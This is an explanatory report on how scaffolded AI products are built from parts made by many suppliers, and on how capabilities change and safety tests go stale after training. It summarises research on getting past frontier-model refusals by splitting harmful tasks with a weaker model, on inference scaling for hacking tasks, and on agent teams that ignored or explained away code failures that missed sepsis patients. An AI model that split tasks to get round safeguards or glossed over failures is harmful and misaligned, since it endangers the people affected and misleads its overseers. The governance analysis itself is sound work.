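# Governing AI Systems That Many Parties Build and Modify After Training

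## What is a scaffolded AI system, and who controls each part?

An AI product such as a coding assistant or a customer-service agent is usually built from parts made by several suppliers. The central part is a foundation model, which turns input text into output text. Ordinary software gives the model instructions and documents, carries out the actions its output calls for, and runs the model again on the results. Other companies provide some of the tools, and the organisation that buys the product adds its own settings. The model and everything around it make up a scaffolded system. Each supplier can usually change its own part without asking the others, often long after the model's training has ended.

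### The parts

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) defines a foundation model as one trained on broad data that others can adapt to many tasks. Examples include OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models. EU law calls such models general-purpose AI models. Training sets a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns input into output. A developer can keep the weights private and sell access through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send text to the model over the internet and get text back. A developer can also publish the weights, as Meta did with Llama 3. People can download an open-weight model like this, run it on their own machines and alter it.

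Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on a much smaller dataset. A hospital group might fine-tune a model on a few thousand discharge letters so that the model's drafts follow the group's standard format. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, but the group doesn't need a copy of them, because some developers and hosts accept training examples over an API and do the training themselves.

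The scaffold is the software that prompts the model, runs it in steps, gives it tools and memory, and acts on its outputs, all without changing its weights. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI, gives the example of AutoGPT, an early program that put OpenAI's GPT-4 in a loop so that each output helped to form the next prompt. Some scaffolds run several models at once, with one proposing solutions and another criticising them. Many engineers say "harness" instead, as does United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026). Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* uses "harness" for the loop and "scaffold" for the prompts and tool descriptions, but the distinction matters little for control, since one builder normally writes both.

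Four smaller parts connect to the scaffold. A system prompt is a standing instruction the builder writes and the scaffold places before the user's words. A bank might use one to limit answers to its own accounts. A tool is a function, such as a weather lookup, that the scaffold can run when the model's output calls for it. Memory is text the scaffold saves from one session and supplies in a later one, such as a note that a customer prefers metric units. An add-on is a skill, plugin or tool server from a third party that adds instructions, code or access. For example, the design company Figma offers a tool server that lets an assistant place its work on a Figma canvas.

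### One request, step by step

Larch is a hypothetical coding assistant. A large AI company, the model developer, trained Larch's underlying model. A cloud company, the host, runs the model on its own machines and sells access by API. A consultancy fine-tuned the model through that API on several thousand repaired payroll programs, which makes it a modifier. A small software firm, the builder, wrote Larch's scaffold and pays to use the consultancy's version of the model.

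Merrow, a company that runs payrolls for other businesses, is the deployer. Its administrator has picked two add-ons from a marketplace. One is a ticket server, which runs on its author's computers and reads and updates Merrow's list of reported bugs. The other is a test-writing skill, a folder containing instructions and a short script, which Merrow has copied onto its programmers' laptops. The administrator also lets Larch read code and edit a working copy, but requires a person to approve any change to the live payroll program.

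Dana, a programmer at Merrow, types one instruction: fix ticket 418, where overtime comes out wrong on night shifts, and add a test.

Before sending anything to the model, the scaffold on Dana's laptop assembles one long text. It contains the builder's system prompt, Merrow's rules, a saved note about which tax tables the tests need, the skill's instructions, descriptions of the ticket tools written by the tools' author and, at the end, Dana's sentence. Five parties have written parts of this text. Labels separate the system prompt from the user's instruction, but the labels are also part of the input, and the model's output follows them only because of its training.

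The model first outputs a request, in a fixed format, to run a tool named get_ticket with the number 418. The model has no direct connection to the ticket list. The scaffold checks the request against Merrow's rules and passes it to the ticket server, which returns the ticket and its comments. Merrow's clients can file tickets, so their words now enter the model's input as well.

The scaffold adds this reply to the text and calls the model again. The next outputs contain a request for the overtime file and a proposed edit. The skill's instructions require a test after every edit, so the scaffold runs the skill's script on the laptop with Dana's access rights. A test fails, the scaffold adds the error message to the next input, and a second edit passes. When an output contains a request to change the live program, the scaffold pauses and shows Dana the edit. Dana approves it. The scaffold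 closes the ticket, saves a note to memory and stops, after the host has run the model nine times in response to Dana's one sentence.

### How the tools connect

Larch's builder wrote no special code for the ticket server because both Larch and the server follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open-source standard for connecting AI applications to outside data and tools. According to Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, every new data source needed a custom connection before MCP. Connecting ten applications to fifty services could therefore require 500 separate connectors. With a shared standard, each of the sixty implements the protocol once.

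Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol in November 2024 and donated it a year later to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund under the Linux Foundation (Model Context Protocol, 2025). Its software kits were then being downloaded more than 97 million times a month, and by July 2026 its maintainers put the figure at close to half a billion (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Downloads are a poor measure of the number of users because automated systems fetch the same kit repeatedly, but ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot all support the standard.

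The protocol has three roles: host, client and server. The host is the program that runs the session, which in the example is Larch's scaffold, not the cloud company that hosts the model. The host starts one client for each server, and each server offers tools. The client first requests the server's list of tools. For each tool, the server returns a name, a description and a form for the inputs, and the scaffold adds these to the model's input. When the model's output contains a call to a tool, the client sends the tool's name and the completed form to the server, which runs the tool and returns the result. Since July 2026, every request has also included the name and version of the calling software. This tells the ticket server's author that Larch is calling but does not identify Dana.

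The Model Context Protocol's architecture limits what each server receives. The full conversation stays with the host application, and a server should not be able to read all of it or see into other servers. This partly protects Merrow's code from the ticket server's author, but the model fills in the form, and nothing in the format prevents it from including a passage of payroll code. For that reason, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that covers tool calls, recommends that applications show the user a tool's inputs before sending them. The isolation does not protect the model from the server, because the server's descriptions and results go straight into the model's input.

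The specification leaves much of the protection to the builder. It recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call, but it doesn't require any particular screen or prompt. It requires clients to treat a server's notes on how its tools behave as untrusted unless the server is trusted, so someone at Merrow or at the builder has to decide which servers to trust.

### Who can see, change and stop what

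The table lists each party's powers in the Larch example. Real contracts vary, particularly over what a host may read and keep.

| Party | Can see | Can change | Can switch off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Its own training data and tests; usage totals from the host | The original model; the terms of use | The host's licence, and with it the model for all the host's customers |
| Host (cloud company) | Inputs and outputs that pass through its API, within its contracts | The model versions on offer; filters on inputs and outputs | The builder's account; any model version |
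| Modifier (consultancy) | Its training examples and test results; no weights, no live use | The fine-tuned version | The fine-tuned version |
| Builder | Scaffold code, system prompt, error reports; Merrow's sessions only if Merrow shares them | The scaffold, the system prompt, the choice of model | Merrow's subscription; either add-on, through an update to Larch |
| Add-on author | Ticket server: each call it receives. Skill: nothing after the download | Ticket server: code and descriptions, at any time. Skill: new releases only | Ticket server: the whole service. Skill: nothing already copied |
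| Marketplace | The listing, the files that authors submit, download counts | Listing rules and search ranking | New downloads, but not installed copies |
| Deployer (Merrow) | Its own code, the session logs on its laptops, the skill's files | Permissions, approved add-ons, saved memory | Larch or either add-on, for all its staff |
| User (Dana) | The proposed edit and the approval screen | The instruction | The session; any action that waits for approval |

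The party with the broadest power to intervene is not the one best placed to see what is going wrong. The model developer could cut off all of the host's customers, but it has no way to notice one bad edit at Merrow. Dana can notice and refuse that edit but can do nothing about the same error at another company.

One organisation often fills several of these roles. Anthropic develops the Claude models, builds a coding assistant on them and runs a directory of add-ons, which listed over 950 tool servers by July 2026, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). Administrators can authorise a connector once for a whole workforce, and the connector's developer gets a dashboard showing adoption, errors and delays. A company that fills several roles sees far more than any single row of the table suggests. Larch is close to the hardest case because a different party fills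 every row.

### Many hands

Suppose that two weeks after Dana's approval, Merrow finds that it has underpaid 3,000 night workers. The edit mishandled shifts that cross midnight, and the consultancy's training examples contained hardly any such shifts. The skill's author had recently made the script skip slow tests, including the one that would have caught the error. The builder had shortened the approval screen, so Dana saw only a summary of the edit. Merrow had required only one approval.

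Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, called this the problem of many hands in a 1996 paper. When many people contribute to a mishap, she wrote, "it may not be obvious who is to blame", because the most visible and immediate causes are often separate from the decisions behind it. At Merrow the visible causes were a faulty edit and Dana's click. The decisions that mattered were about training examples, slow tests and screen design, and none of the people who made them was deciding night workers' pay.

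*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, describes four levels at which the problem arises. Inside a company, no one person is responsible for every development decision. Separate teams write modules and bring in other people's software. The finished system then depends on other systems, as Larch depends on the ticket server. Hardware can also be at fault, though it plays no part at Merrow. The paper also discusses the reuse of trained models. A builder who adopts one is using a component that many people have already worked on, and in Larch's case a consultancy has since altered it.

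Cooper and colleagues regard tracing such harms as a solvable technical problem, which seems right for Larch if the records survive. The host may have the inputs and outputs, Merrow has the logs on its laptops, and the skill's author has a history of changes to the script. An investigator would need all of these records, from firms that may have no contracts with one another. Even a complete trace would not settle whether the skill's author should have warned that the script skips slow tests, or the administrator should have checked before using it on payroll. The same paper notes that reuse makes it hard to divide responsibility between stating a component's limits and checking its fitness for a use. Mazin Gilbert, who directs the Agentic AI Foundation (2026), reported in October 2026 that new member companies deploying agents were asking who is accountable when an agent acts for them.

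### Three difficulties for governance

The first difficulty is the number of people and companies that make models. Williams and colleagues cite a count of over 900,000 models on the Hugging Face Hub, a site for sharing models, many of them apparently modified versions of earlier ones. The people who modify models range from lone hobbyists to multinationals. However, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 agents and found that nearly all rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. Rules for a few large developers are therefore practical to enforce, but they leave out most of the people who modify models.

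The second is that some parts are hidden. Merrow cannot inspect the model's training or the ticket server's code, and the model developer has never heard of Merrow. Williams and colleagues point out that a modifier may not know enough to notice that it has weakened a model's safeguards, and that the original developer is unlikely to foresee every modification.

The third is change after training. The host can retire a model version, the builder can rewrite the system prompt overnight, and Larch's memory grows with each session. The protocol lets a server's list of tools change over time and recommends notifying subscribed clients when it does. The notice covers only changes to the list, so if the ticket server's author rewrites the code behind a tool but leaves its name, description and input form the same, Merrow's administrator gets no notice.

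## How far can a system's abilities and behaviour change after training?

After training, a scaffolded system can gain new abilities and can also start to use its existing ones differently. If Larch's builder adds a tool that searches large programs quickly, Larch may be able to fix bugs it couldn't fix before. If the builder instead deletes the system prompt's instruction to ask before removing a file, Larch gains no new abilities, but Merrow is more likely to lose a file. Researchers have measured gains in ability in some detail, while much of the evidence on changed behaviour comes from incidents.

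### Counting improvements in training compute

Developers measure ability with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that produce a score. Improvements on different benchmarks are hard to compare, because ten more points on a maths benchmark may be a much bigger or smaller advance than ten more on a test of general knowledge. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain, in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. It is the factor by which training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model) would have to increase to give the same improvement as a change made after training.

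Davidson and colleagues estimate the gain from a change by comparing a model's scores with and without it. If the model was trained with compute C, they use larger models from the same family to find C′, the training compute at which an unchanged model would reach the higher score. The gain is C′ ÷ C. They took scores from other researchers' papers rather than running experiments, and these scores often gave only a lower bound on the gain.

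They estimate a gain of at least 20 for Toolformer. Its makers started with GPT-J, a model of about 6 billion parameters that took roughly 1.5 × 10²² operations to train, and fine-tuned it to use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar and two other tools. It then outscored GPT-3, which took about 3.1 × 10²³ operations to train, on tests of facts, maths and dates. The gain is GPT-3's training operations divided by GPT-J's.

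The fine-tuning took less than a thousandth of the compute used in the original training. The model processed about 262 million tokens (words and word fragments). At six operations per parameter for each token, that comes to about 9.4 × 10¹⁸ operations.

Davidson and colleagues sorted such changes into five kinds. The table gives one example of each.

| Kind of change | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of original training | Cost of each answer |
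|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Fine-tune a model to use a calculator, search engine and calendar (Toolformer) | Over 20 on facts, maths and dates; none on translation | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Prompting | Show the model worked examples that reason step by step | About 9 on some maths and common-sense tests; less on others | None | Up to 10 times |
| Scaffolding | Have the model try actions, rate them and search for the best sequence (LATS) | Over 10 on a programming test | None | About 80 times |
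| Choosing among solutions | Generate 100 answers and have a fine-tuned model pick one | Over 26 on maths word problems | About 0.05% | About 200 times |
| Data | Fine-tune on carefully cleaned scientific papers (Minerva) | About 5 on easier science and maths tests; over 67 on harder ones | About 10% | Unchanged |

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, a summary by Epoch AI, which collaborated on the paper, reports gains equivalent to using 5 to 20 times the training compute, for less than 1% of the cost. That figure covers only the one-time cost. LATS needs no further training, but on the programming test it generates five candidates at each of up to eight stages and runs the model twice for each candidate, which makes up to 80 runs instead of one. The added cost would matter to a company with millions of users, but might not to someone who wants a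 single difficult answer.

### Where the measure breaks down

How much a model gains from changes after training depends on the task. Toolformer had access to a translation tool but translated no better. OpenAI fine-tuned InstructGPT on human demonstrations and ratings. It showed a gain of over 3,900 when people judged how well it followed instructions, but no gain on many standard language tests. The larger figure overstates the improvement because OpenAI had trained the model to maximise people's ratings.

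A huge gain can also mean that extra training compute does little to raise scores on a particular test. Davidson and colleagues fitted a simple curve to Minerva's scores and got a gain of 1.2 million on one maths benchmark, and they regarded some of these estimates as implausibly high. On a test of multi-step questions, an earlier scaffold called ReAct scored 32 and LATS scored 71. The 39-point difference is evidence that scaffolds matter, but converting it into a gain of about 400 relied on a curve drawn through two data points. Even the Toolformer estimate is flawed, because GPT-J and GPT-3 come from different model families and differ in more than compute.

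Multiplying the gains from separate improvements may overstate their combined effect. If a tool and a prompting method each have a gain of 10, their combined gain may be well below 100, because both may help with the same problems. The paper had too little data to settle this, but the results of AlphaCode, a system that writes programs, show how uneven the steps can be. Its developers added six improvements in turn to a model that solved 6.7% of problems. The third lowered the rate from 7.7% to 6.8%, the fourth raised it to 10.6%, and the sixth left it at 12.2%, slightly lower than after the fifth. Together, the six improvements had a gain of about 6.

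Gains may also change with the size of the model. Step-by-step prompting, for example, usually helps larger models more. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, uses hypothetical numbers to make the same point about training methods: a method might improve efficiency by 1.1 times in a small training run and 4 times in a run 100,000 times larger. A gain measured on a 2022 model is therefore a poor guide to what the same technique does for a 2026 model. The survey is good evidence that cheap changes can matter a great deal, but it only weakly indicates how large an effect any particular change will have.

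### The same model with a larger budget

Calculating a compute-equivalent gain for recent models is even harder, because it requires training compute figures that companies rarely publish. Recent studies have mostly taken the simpler approach of measuring how much better a model performs when it can work for longer. Running a trained model is called inference, and an inference budget limits the tokens or steps a system may use on a task.

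The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular tested this on hacking tasks. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, compares models released in November 2025 with earlier ones. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed up to 1,000 steps. Both used software that condensed the earlier part of a long attempt so the model could keep going.

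Every model did better with a larger token budget, and the newer models made better use of the extra tokens. About 8% of AISI's tasks went unsolved until the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI illustrates this with a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million. That is about four and a half doublings, so each would add between five and six points and require twice as many extra tokens as the one before.

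Attempts at AISI's limit are still cheap, costing about $10 on average and always less than $60. However, the study covers only hacking, its samples are too small to determine exact success rates, and it cannot separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's.

A broader experiment shows that extra inference compute does not always help. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI the same simple scaffold and let them run far past the usual limits. The table shows the average improvement.

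| Benchmark | Usual limit, in tokens | Raised limit | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

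The gains in the top two rows varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath result is based on only 12 problems. The software tests improved little partly because their usual token limits were already high. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, which starts from 1 million tokens instead of the usual limits, scores on the same two tests rise by about 25% by 10 million tokens. HealthBench's usual limit is very low, yet the models gained almost nothing from 600 times as many tokens. AISI's explanation is that longer work helps when a system can check itself, for example by running code or trying out an attack.

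One part of the experiment comes close to a comparison of scaffolds. In half of the runs, the software reported whether each of the model's answers was correct, and in the other half it only confirmed that the answer had been saved. On Humanity's Last Exam, the chance to resubmit added 25 points with this feedback and 9 without it, with the same models. McFadyen and colleagues counted a question as solved if any submission was right. This is generous, since a user without an answer key would not know which submission to believe, though an attacker can see whether a break-in has worked without one.

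Models also appear able to handle longer tasks when they have larger token budgets. AISI estimates how long a human would need to do the hacking tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. For one recent model, that time rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens to about 4 hours with 50 million. No model with a budget below 30 million tokens finished AISI's simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours.

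Good recent comparisons of whole scaffolds are scarcer, because most of these studies deliberately hold the scaffold fixed. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) treats the difference between ordinary and carefully optimised scaffolds, tools and prompts as large enough to need separate forecasts. If anything, the budget studies understate what a determined builder could achieve, since McFadyen and colleagues chose simple methods to find a lower bound.

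### The same abilities, used differently

A system's behaviour can also change without any improvement in its abilities. In May 2025, Grok, a chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* describes a user who asked about the baseball player Max Scherzer's salary and received an explanation of the supposed genocide and an anti-apartheid song.

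xAI's own account puts the cause in the system prompt. The company's post, which appears in Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025), dates the change to about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May and calls it an "unauthorized modification". According to the fuller statement that IT-Online quotes, the new text "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic" and violated xAI's policies. The company also admitted that the edit had skipped its normal code review, as BetaNews' *Elon Musk’s xAI admits Grok AI was manipulated* reported. Nothing in this account involves retraining the model. Someone with access changed a passage of text, and Grok's public answers changed with it.

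Grok's strange answers stopped within a few hours, but xAI took more than a day to explain them, according to Platformer. Until then, outsiders could not tell whether the cause was a prompt edit, a new model or a fault in the data Grok retrieved. The Decoder (2025) noted that xAI had not clarified whether the same edit caused answers in which Grok questioned the Holocaust's death toll, and that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February.

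xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and to stop employees from altering them without review. These are sensible measures, but they did not prevent another failure in July, when Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler". NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reported that xAI then removed a directive from the prompt. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that models don't "precisely understand their system prompts". A reviewer who reads a new instruction and finds it reasonable may therefore still fail to predict its effect.

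Behaviour can also shift in ways that a published prompt doesn't show. A host may replace a model without changing its name, so Larch's builder could send the same request on Monday and Tuesday and get different kinds of answers. The new model may be better on average but worse at a particular task. AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the set, and a payroll company could be relying on those tasks.

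Memory changes a system's behaviour without any decision by a supplier. When the tax year ends, Larch's saved note about tax tables is wrong, and every later session starts with the error. A client's comment on a ticket could also end up in a saved note and keep influencing Larch's edits long after the ticket is closed. Two companies that bought identical copies of Larch on the same day would have different systems a year later.

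Permissions change what effects a model's output can have. If Merrow's administrator removes the requirement for human approval, the model may produce the same faulty edit as before, but the edit now reaches the live payroll program before anyone has read it. Changes to permissions and connections also blur the line between behaviour and ability. Davidson and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers gave GPT-4 access to laboratory hardware, including a liquid-handling robot. Given a request as short as one to make ibuprofen, the system could look up the chemistry and write code for the robot. A model without that connection could not move liquids however much extra training it received, so the compute-equivalent gain has no meaning for such a change.

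### Training compute as a trigger for rules

Several laws use training compute to decide which models need the most scrutiny. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and California's 2025 law on frontier models sets its threshold at 10²⁶. The rationale is that more training compute generally produces a more capable model. This is usually true within one family of models and one set of methods, but developers keep changing their methods.

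In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that set new records, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, as reported in Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). The figure includes the later stages of training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. A commenter there points out that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more.

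Much of the gap comes from what developers do after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that pretraining loss, the usual measure of progress in that stage, does not reflect the reinforcement learning that follows, when a developer trains the model to solve problems and write code. Three successive Claude Sonnet models had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of ability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its o3 model but a lower score, 137 against 149. Radar Digital cautions that the companies measure loss on different data and that the index scores come from different test settings, so the comparison within the Sonnet series is more reliable.

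Pretraining runs have not grown steadily either. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites an Epoch AI estimate that GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than its predecessor. Even a complete count of training operations leaves out the 50 million tokens that a user may devote to one task after training, as well as the scaffold, the tools and the permissions.

Defenders of compute thresholds can answer that training compute is easy to estimate before a run begins, whereas a benchmark score requires a finished model, a scaffold and a budget, all of which people can dispute. To estimate compute, a developer multiplies the number of chips by their speed and the planned training time. For example, 50,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need about 58 days to reach 10²⁶ operations. Few organisations can assemble such a cluster, and it is hard to hide.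 Davidson and colleagues accept that monitoring large numbers of chips could identify the training of frontier models, and they recommend keeping rules for training and adding rules for later changes.

This seems a good reason for regulators to use compute as a first filter when deciding whom to question while there is still time to act, though it is a weak reason to treat compute as a measure of danger. The threshold also needs to be reset as methods improve. A threshold of 10²⁶ operations misses a record-setting model that needs fewer, while a lower threshold catches more such models along with many that pose little risk. The poster backslashN sees a worse problem for international agreements that rely on tracking large clusters, because untracked clusters may soon be big enough to train dangerous models.

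The filter hardly works for modifiers. One of the chips in the example above could do the calculations for Toolformer's fine-tuning in under seven hours. The EU has a separate compute threshold for modifiers, set by default at a third of the original model's training compute. The most compute-intensive change in Davidson and colleagues' survey used about a tenth of the original model's training compute.

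## Do safety tests of a model still hold for the systems built on it?

Before releasing a foundation model, a large developer usually tests whether it could help someone cause serious harm, for example by breaking into a computer network or making a weapon, and how it responds to requests it should refuse. The results hold for a system like Larch only to the extent that Larch resembles the test conditions. Almost everyone who supplies a part of Larch can make it more or less like those conditions.

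### What a passed test establishes

Suppose Larch's model developer tests its model on 100 hacking tasks and the model completes none. If the tasks are a fair sample of their kind, the true success rate on such tasks is very probably below 3%. But that figure applies only to the model with the scaffold, tools and token budget used in the test. Testers call getting a model to perform at its best "elicitation", and weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is. On AISI's simulated network attack, for instance, a tester who stopped at 10 million tokens would have recorded only failures.

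Tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests hold for a system built on it only if the safeguards are unchanged and a harmful request still looks harmful in the text that reaches the model. The consultancy that fine-tuned Larch's model may have weakened the safeguards without noticing.

Test results also depend on the people who use the system. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic had Claude run a small office vending machine. The first attempt lost money. Anthropic then brought in newer models and a second AI agent as "CEO", and results in its own offices improved substantially. At the headquarters of the Wall Street Journal, the same system lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

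Engineers in older industries avoid part of this problem by assessing a complete system where people will use it. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, call this downstream safety and give the example of assessing a self-driving car for particular road layouts and speed limits. Safety work on foundation models is typically upstream, which means it covers dangers that don't depend on any one application, such as a model explaining how to make a bomb. A developer that sells one model to thousands of builders can hardly assess their products in use, because most of those products don't exist yet when it runs its tests.

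### Models that pass alone and fail together

*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2025) studies how an attacker can combine a frontier model that has strong safeguards with a weaker model that has few. Many harmful projects include difficult work that is harmless on its own and easy work that is plainly malicious. The frontier model can do the difficult work without receiving a request it should refuse, and the weaker model can do the rest.

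The experiments covered four kinds of output: code with a deliberate security flaw, hacking scripts, nude images, and tweets meant to lower someone's opinion of a politician. The table gives success rates for the first three. Where the researchers also had a single model do the task in stages, the table shows that model's better result.

| Task | Models | Weaker model alone | Frontier model alone | Both together |
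|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code with a deliberate flaw | Llama 2 70B and Claude 3 Opus | 3.3% | 0% | 42.7% |
| Hacking scripts | Mixtral 8x7B and Claude 3 Opus | 10.8% | 1.5% | 21.5% |
| Nude images, ordinary activities | Stable Diffusion 1.5 and DALL-E 3 | 4% | 0% | 14% |
| Nude images, unrealistic settings | Stable Diffusion 1.5 and DALL-E 3 | 2% | 0% | 30% |
| Nude images, yoga on a beach | Stable Diffusion 1.5 and DALL-E 3 | 12% | 1% | 54% |

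The two models in the top row failed for different reasons. Claude 3 Opus nearly always refused, while Llama 2 70B usually answered but wrote code that didn't work. Llama alone barely improved when it worked in stages, so most of the increase to 43% came from adding the second model.

The tweet experiment is the weakest of the four. The combination beat either model alone, by 5% when the tweets had to sway one user and by 33% when they had to sway two at once, but GPT-4 simulated all the users. GPT-4 also judged the code and the scripts, and another model had written the tasks. The image results are more reliable because the researchers labelled the images by hand without knowing which models had made them.

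Some of the weaker models were not very safe on their own. Mistral 7B produced flawed code on request 24% of the time alone and 50% of the time with a frontier model's help. Mixtral gained little on the same task, and nothing when its partner was the smallest Claude model. The Llama result is the clearest case of two models that would each pass a test alone but fail it together. All of these models are now several generations old, so the 43% rate is weak evidence of the rate for current ones. Jones and colleagues expect the problem to grow, because success generally rose as either model improved. They also acknowledge that a better way of getting around the frontier model's refusals might have worked as well as using a second model.

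The study implies that a test result can go out of date even if nobody has changed the model. Ten models make 45 possible pairs, and an eleventh adds ten more, even if the company releasing it has never dealt with the other developers. Jones and colleagues therefore want developers to keep testing for as long as a model is in use.

### Teams of agents

Builders also combine models for ordinary reasons, often by running several copies of the same model as a team. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. It followed up a study by many of the same researchers, *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues).

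In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, which the instructions described as fatal if missed. Treatment cost $4,000 a patient and discharge $500. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. No program could do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis and the budget covered treatment for only 14. Catching the required 27 cases would cost an average of at least $1,445 a patient.

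With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. The drop was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and about 1 for Sonnet 4.6. The models ranked differently on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest drop, at 3 points, and the other four models lost between 12 and 17. A good result for one agent, or for a team on one task, was therefore a poor guide to how a team would do on another task.

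Srinivasan and colleagues trace much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to the others. Agents that wrote only one module were less likely to run the whole program on real data. When they found that it missed sick patients, they more often ignored the failure, explained it away or left it to another agent. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. Once the analysis accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, found the harm and tried to fix it, the difference fell to 4 points.

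This is good evidence, but not proof. Another Claude model labelled the transcripts, and it had each run's outcome before reading them, though it had to support every label with a quotation. On the news task, these behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

Many obvious remedies did little. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems in the whole system. Telling every programmer agent that it was personally responsible for safety did not reliably help either. A group chat helped somewhat on the sepsis task with the two most capable models. A written safety specification from the project manager helped modestly, apparently by making each agent more cautious, since it didn't lead to more testing.

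Naming one agent as safety lead, with authority to change any file, worked better, though unevenly. The lead and the specification together brought teams back to about the level of a single agent on both the sepsis and news tasks, except that Opus 4.6 teams stayed 8 points short on the news task. In another test, on consulting proposals, Opus 4.1 teams with an independent ethics lead scored higher on ethics than a single agent did.

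The study covers only Claude models, and both programming tasks forced a choice between safety and money. "Less safe" means that a team gave safety less weight than a single agent did, and a hospital with a fixed budget might dispute which choice was right. The remedy also requires someone with authority over the whole system. Each team in the study had a single builder who could appoint a lead, but nobody at Merrow can edit all three of the fine-tuned model, the scaffold and the ticket server.

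### Effects that pass from part to part

Most parts of a scaffolded system are not agents, and parts that are harmless on their own can still cause harm together. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) gives the example of a company's mental-health chatbot. An employee writes that they feel overwhelmed, and a database adds their recent messages about deadlines and late nights. An outside AI service classifies all this as a crisis. A language model then writes a reply suitable for someone in crisis, and the employee's passing complaint about stress ends up as a formal report in the employer's files.

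Testing the language model alone would reveal no fault, since its reply suits the information it received. The database also returned what it should have. The classifier may have flagged a crisis too readily, but its tests might never have included a week of someone's work messages. Neumann and Singh call this build-up of effects a cascade. As with Merrow's payroll error, the people who could explain the outcome may each know only part of what happened.

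Testing the finished product catches more of these failures but often can't show where they began. It also has to cover many versions. If Larch has seven parts that can change separately, and three versions of each are in use, there are 2,187 possible combinations. Neumann and Singh want audits that follow data from component to component as well as checking the final output. Their conceptual argument is a good reason to test the connections most likely to matter, such as the one between Larch's test script and its approval screen, but they don't measure how often cascades cause harm or estimate how much risk a model-only test misses.

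### Is safety a property of the model?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had already argued more broadly in 2024 that most questions about misuse can't be answered without specifying where and how people will use the model. Their essay, *AI safety is not a model property*, appeared in the newsletter AI Snake Oil.

Their best example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email to trick someone into opening a harmful link. The email may be an ordinary note about a project deadline. Only the linked page is malicious, and the model never receives it. A model that refused to write such emails would have to refuse to write most emails. Disinformation raises the same difficulty, because someone can ask for an accurate summary of a news story and add the misleading context later.

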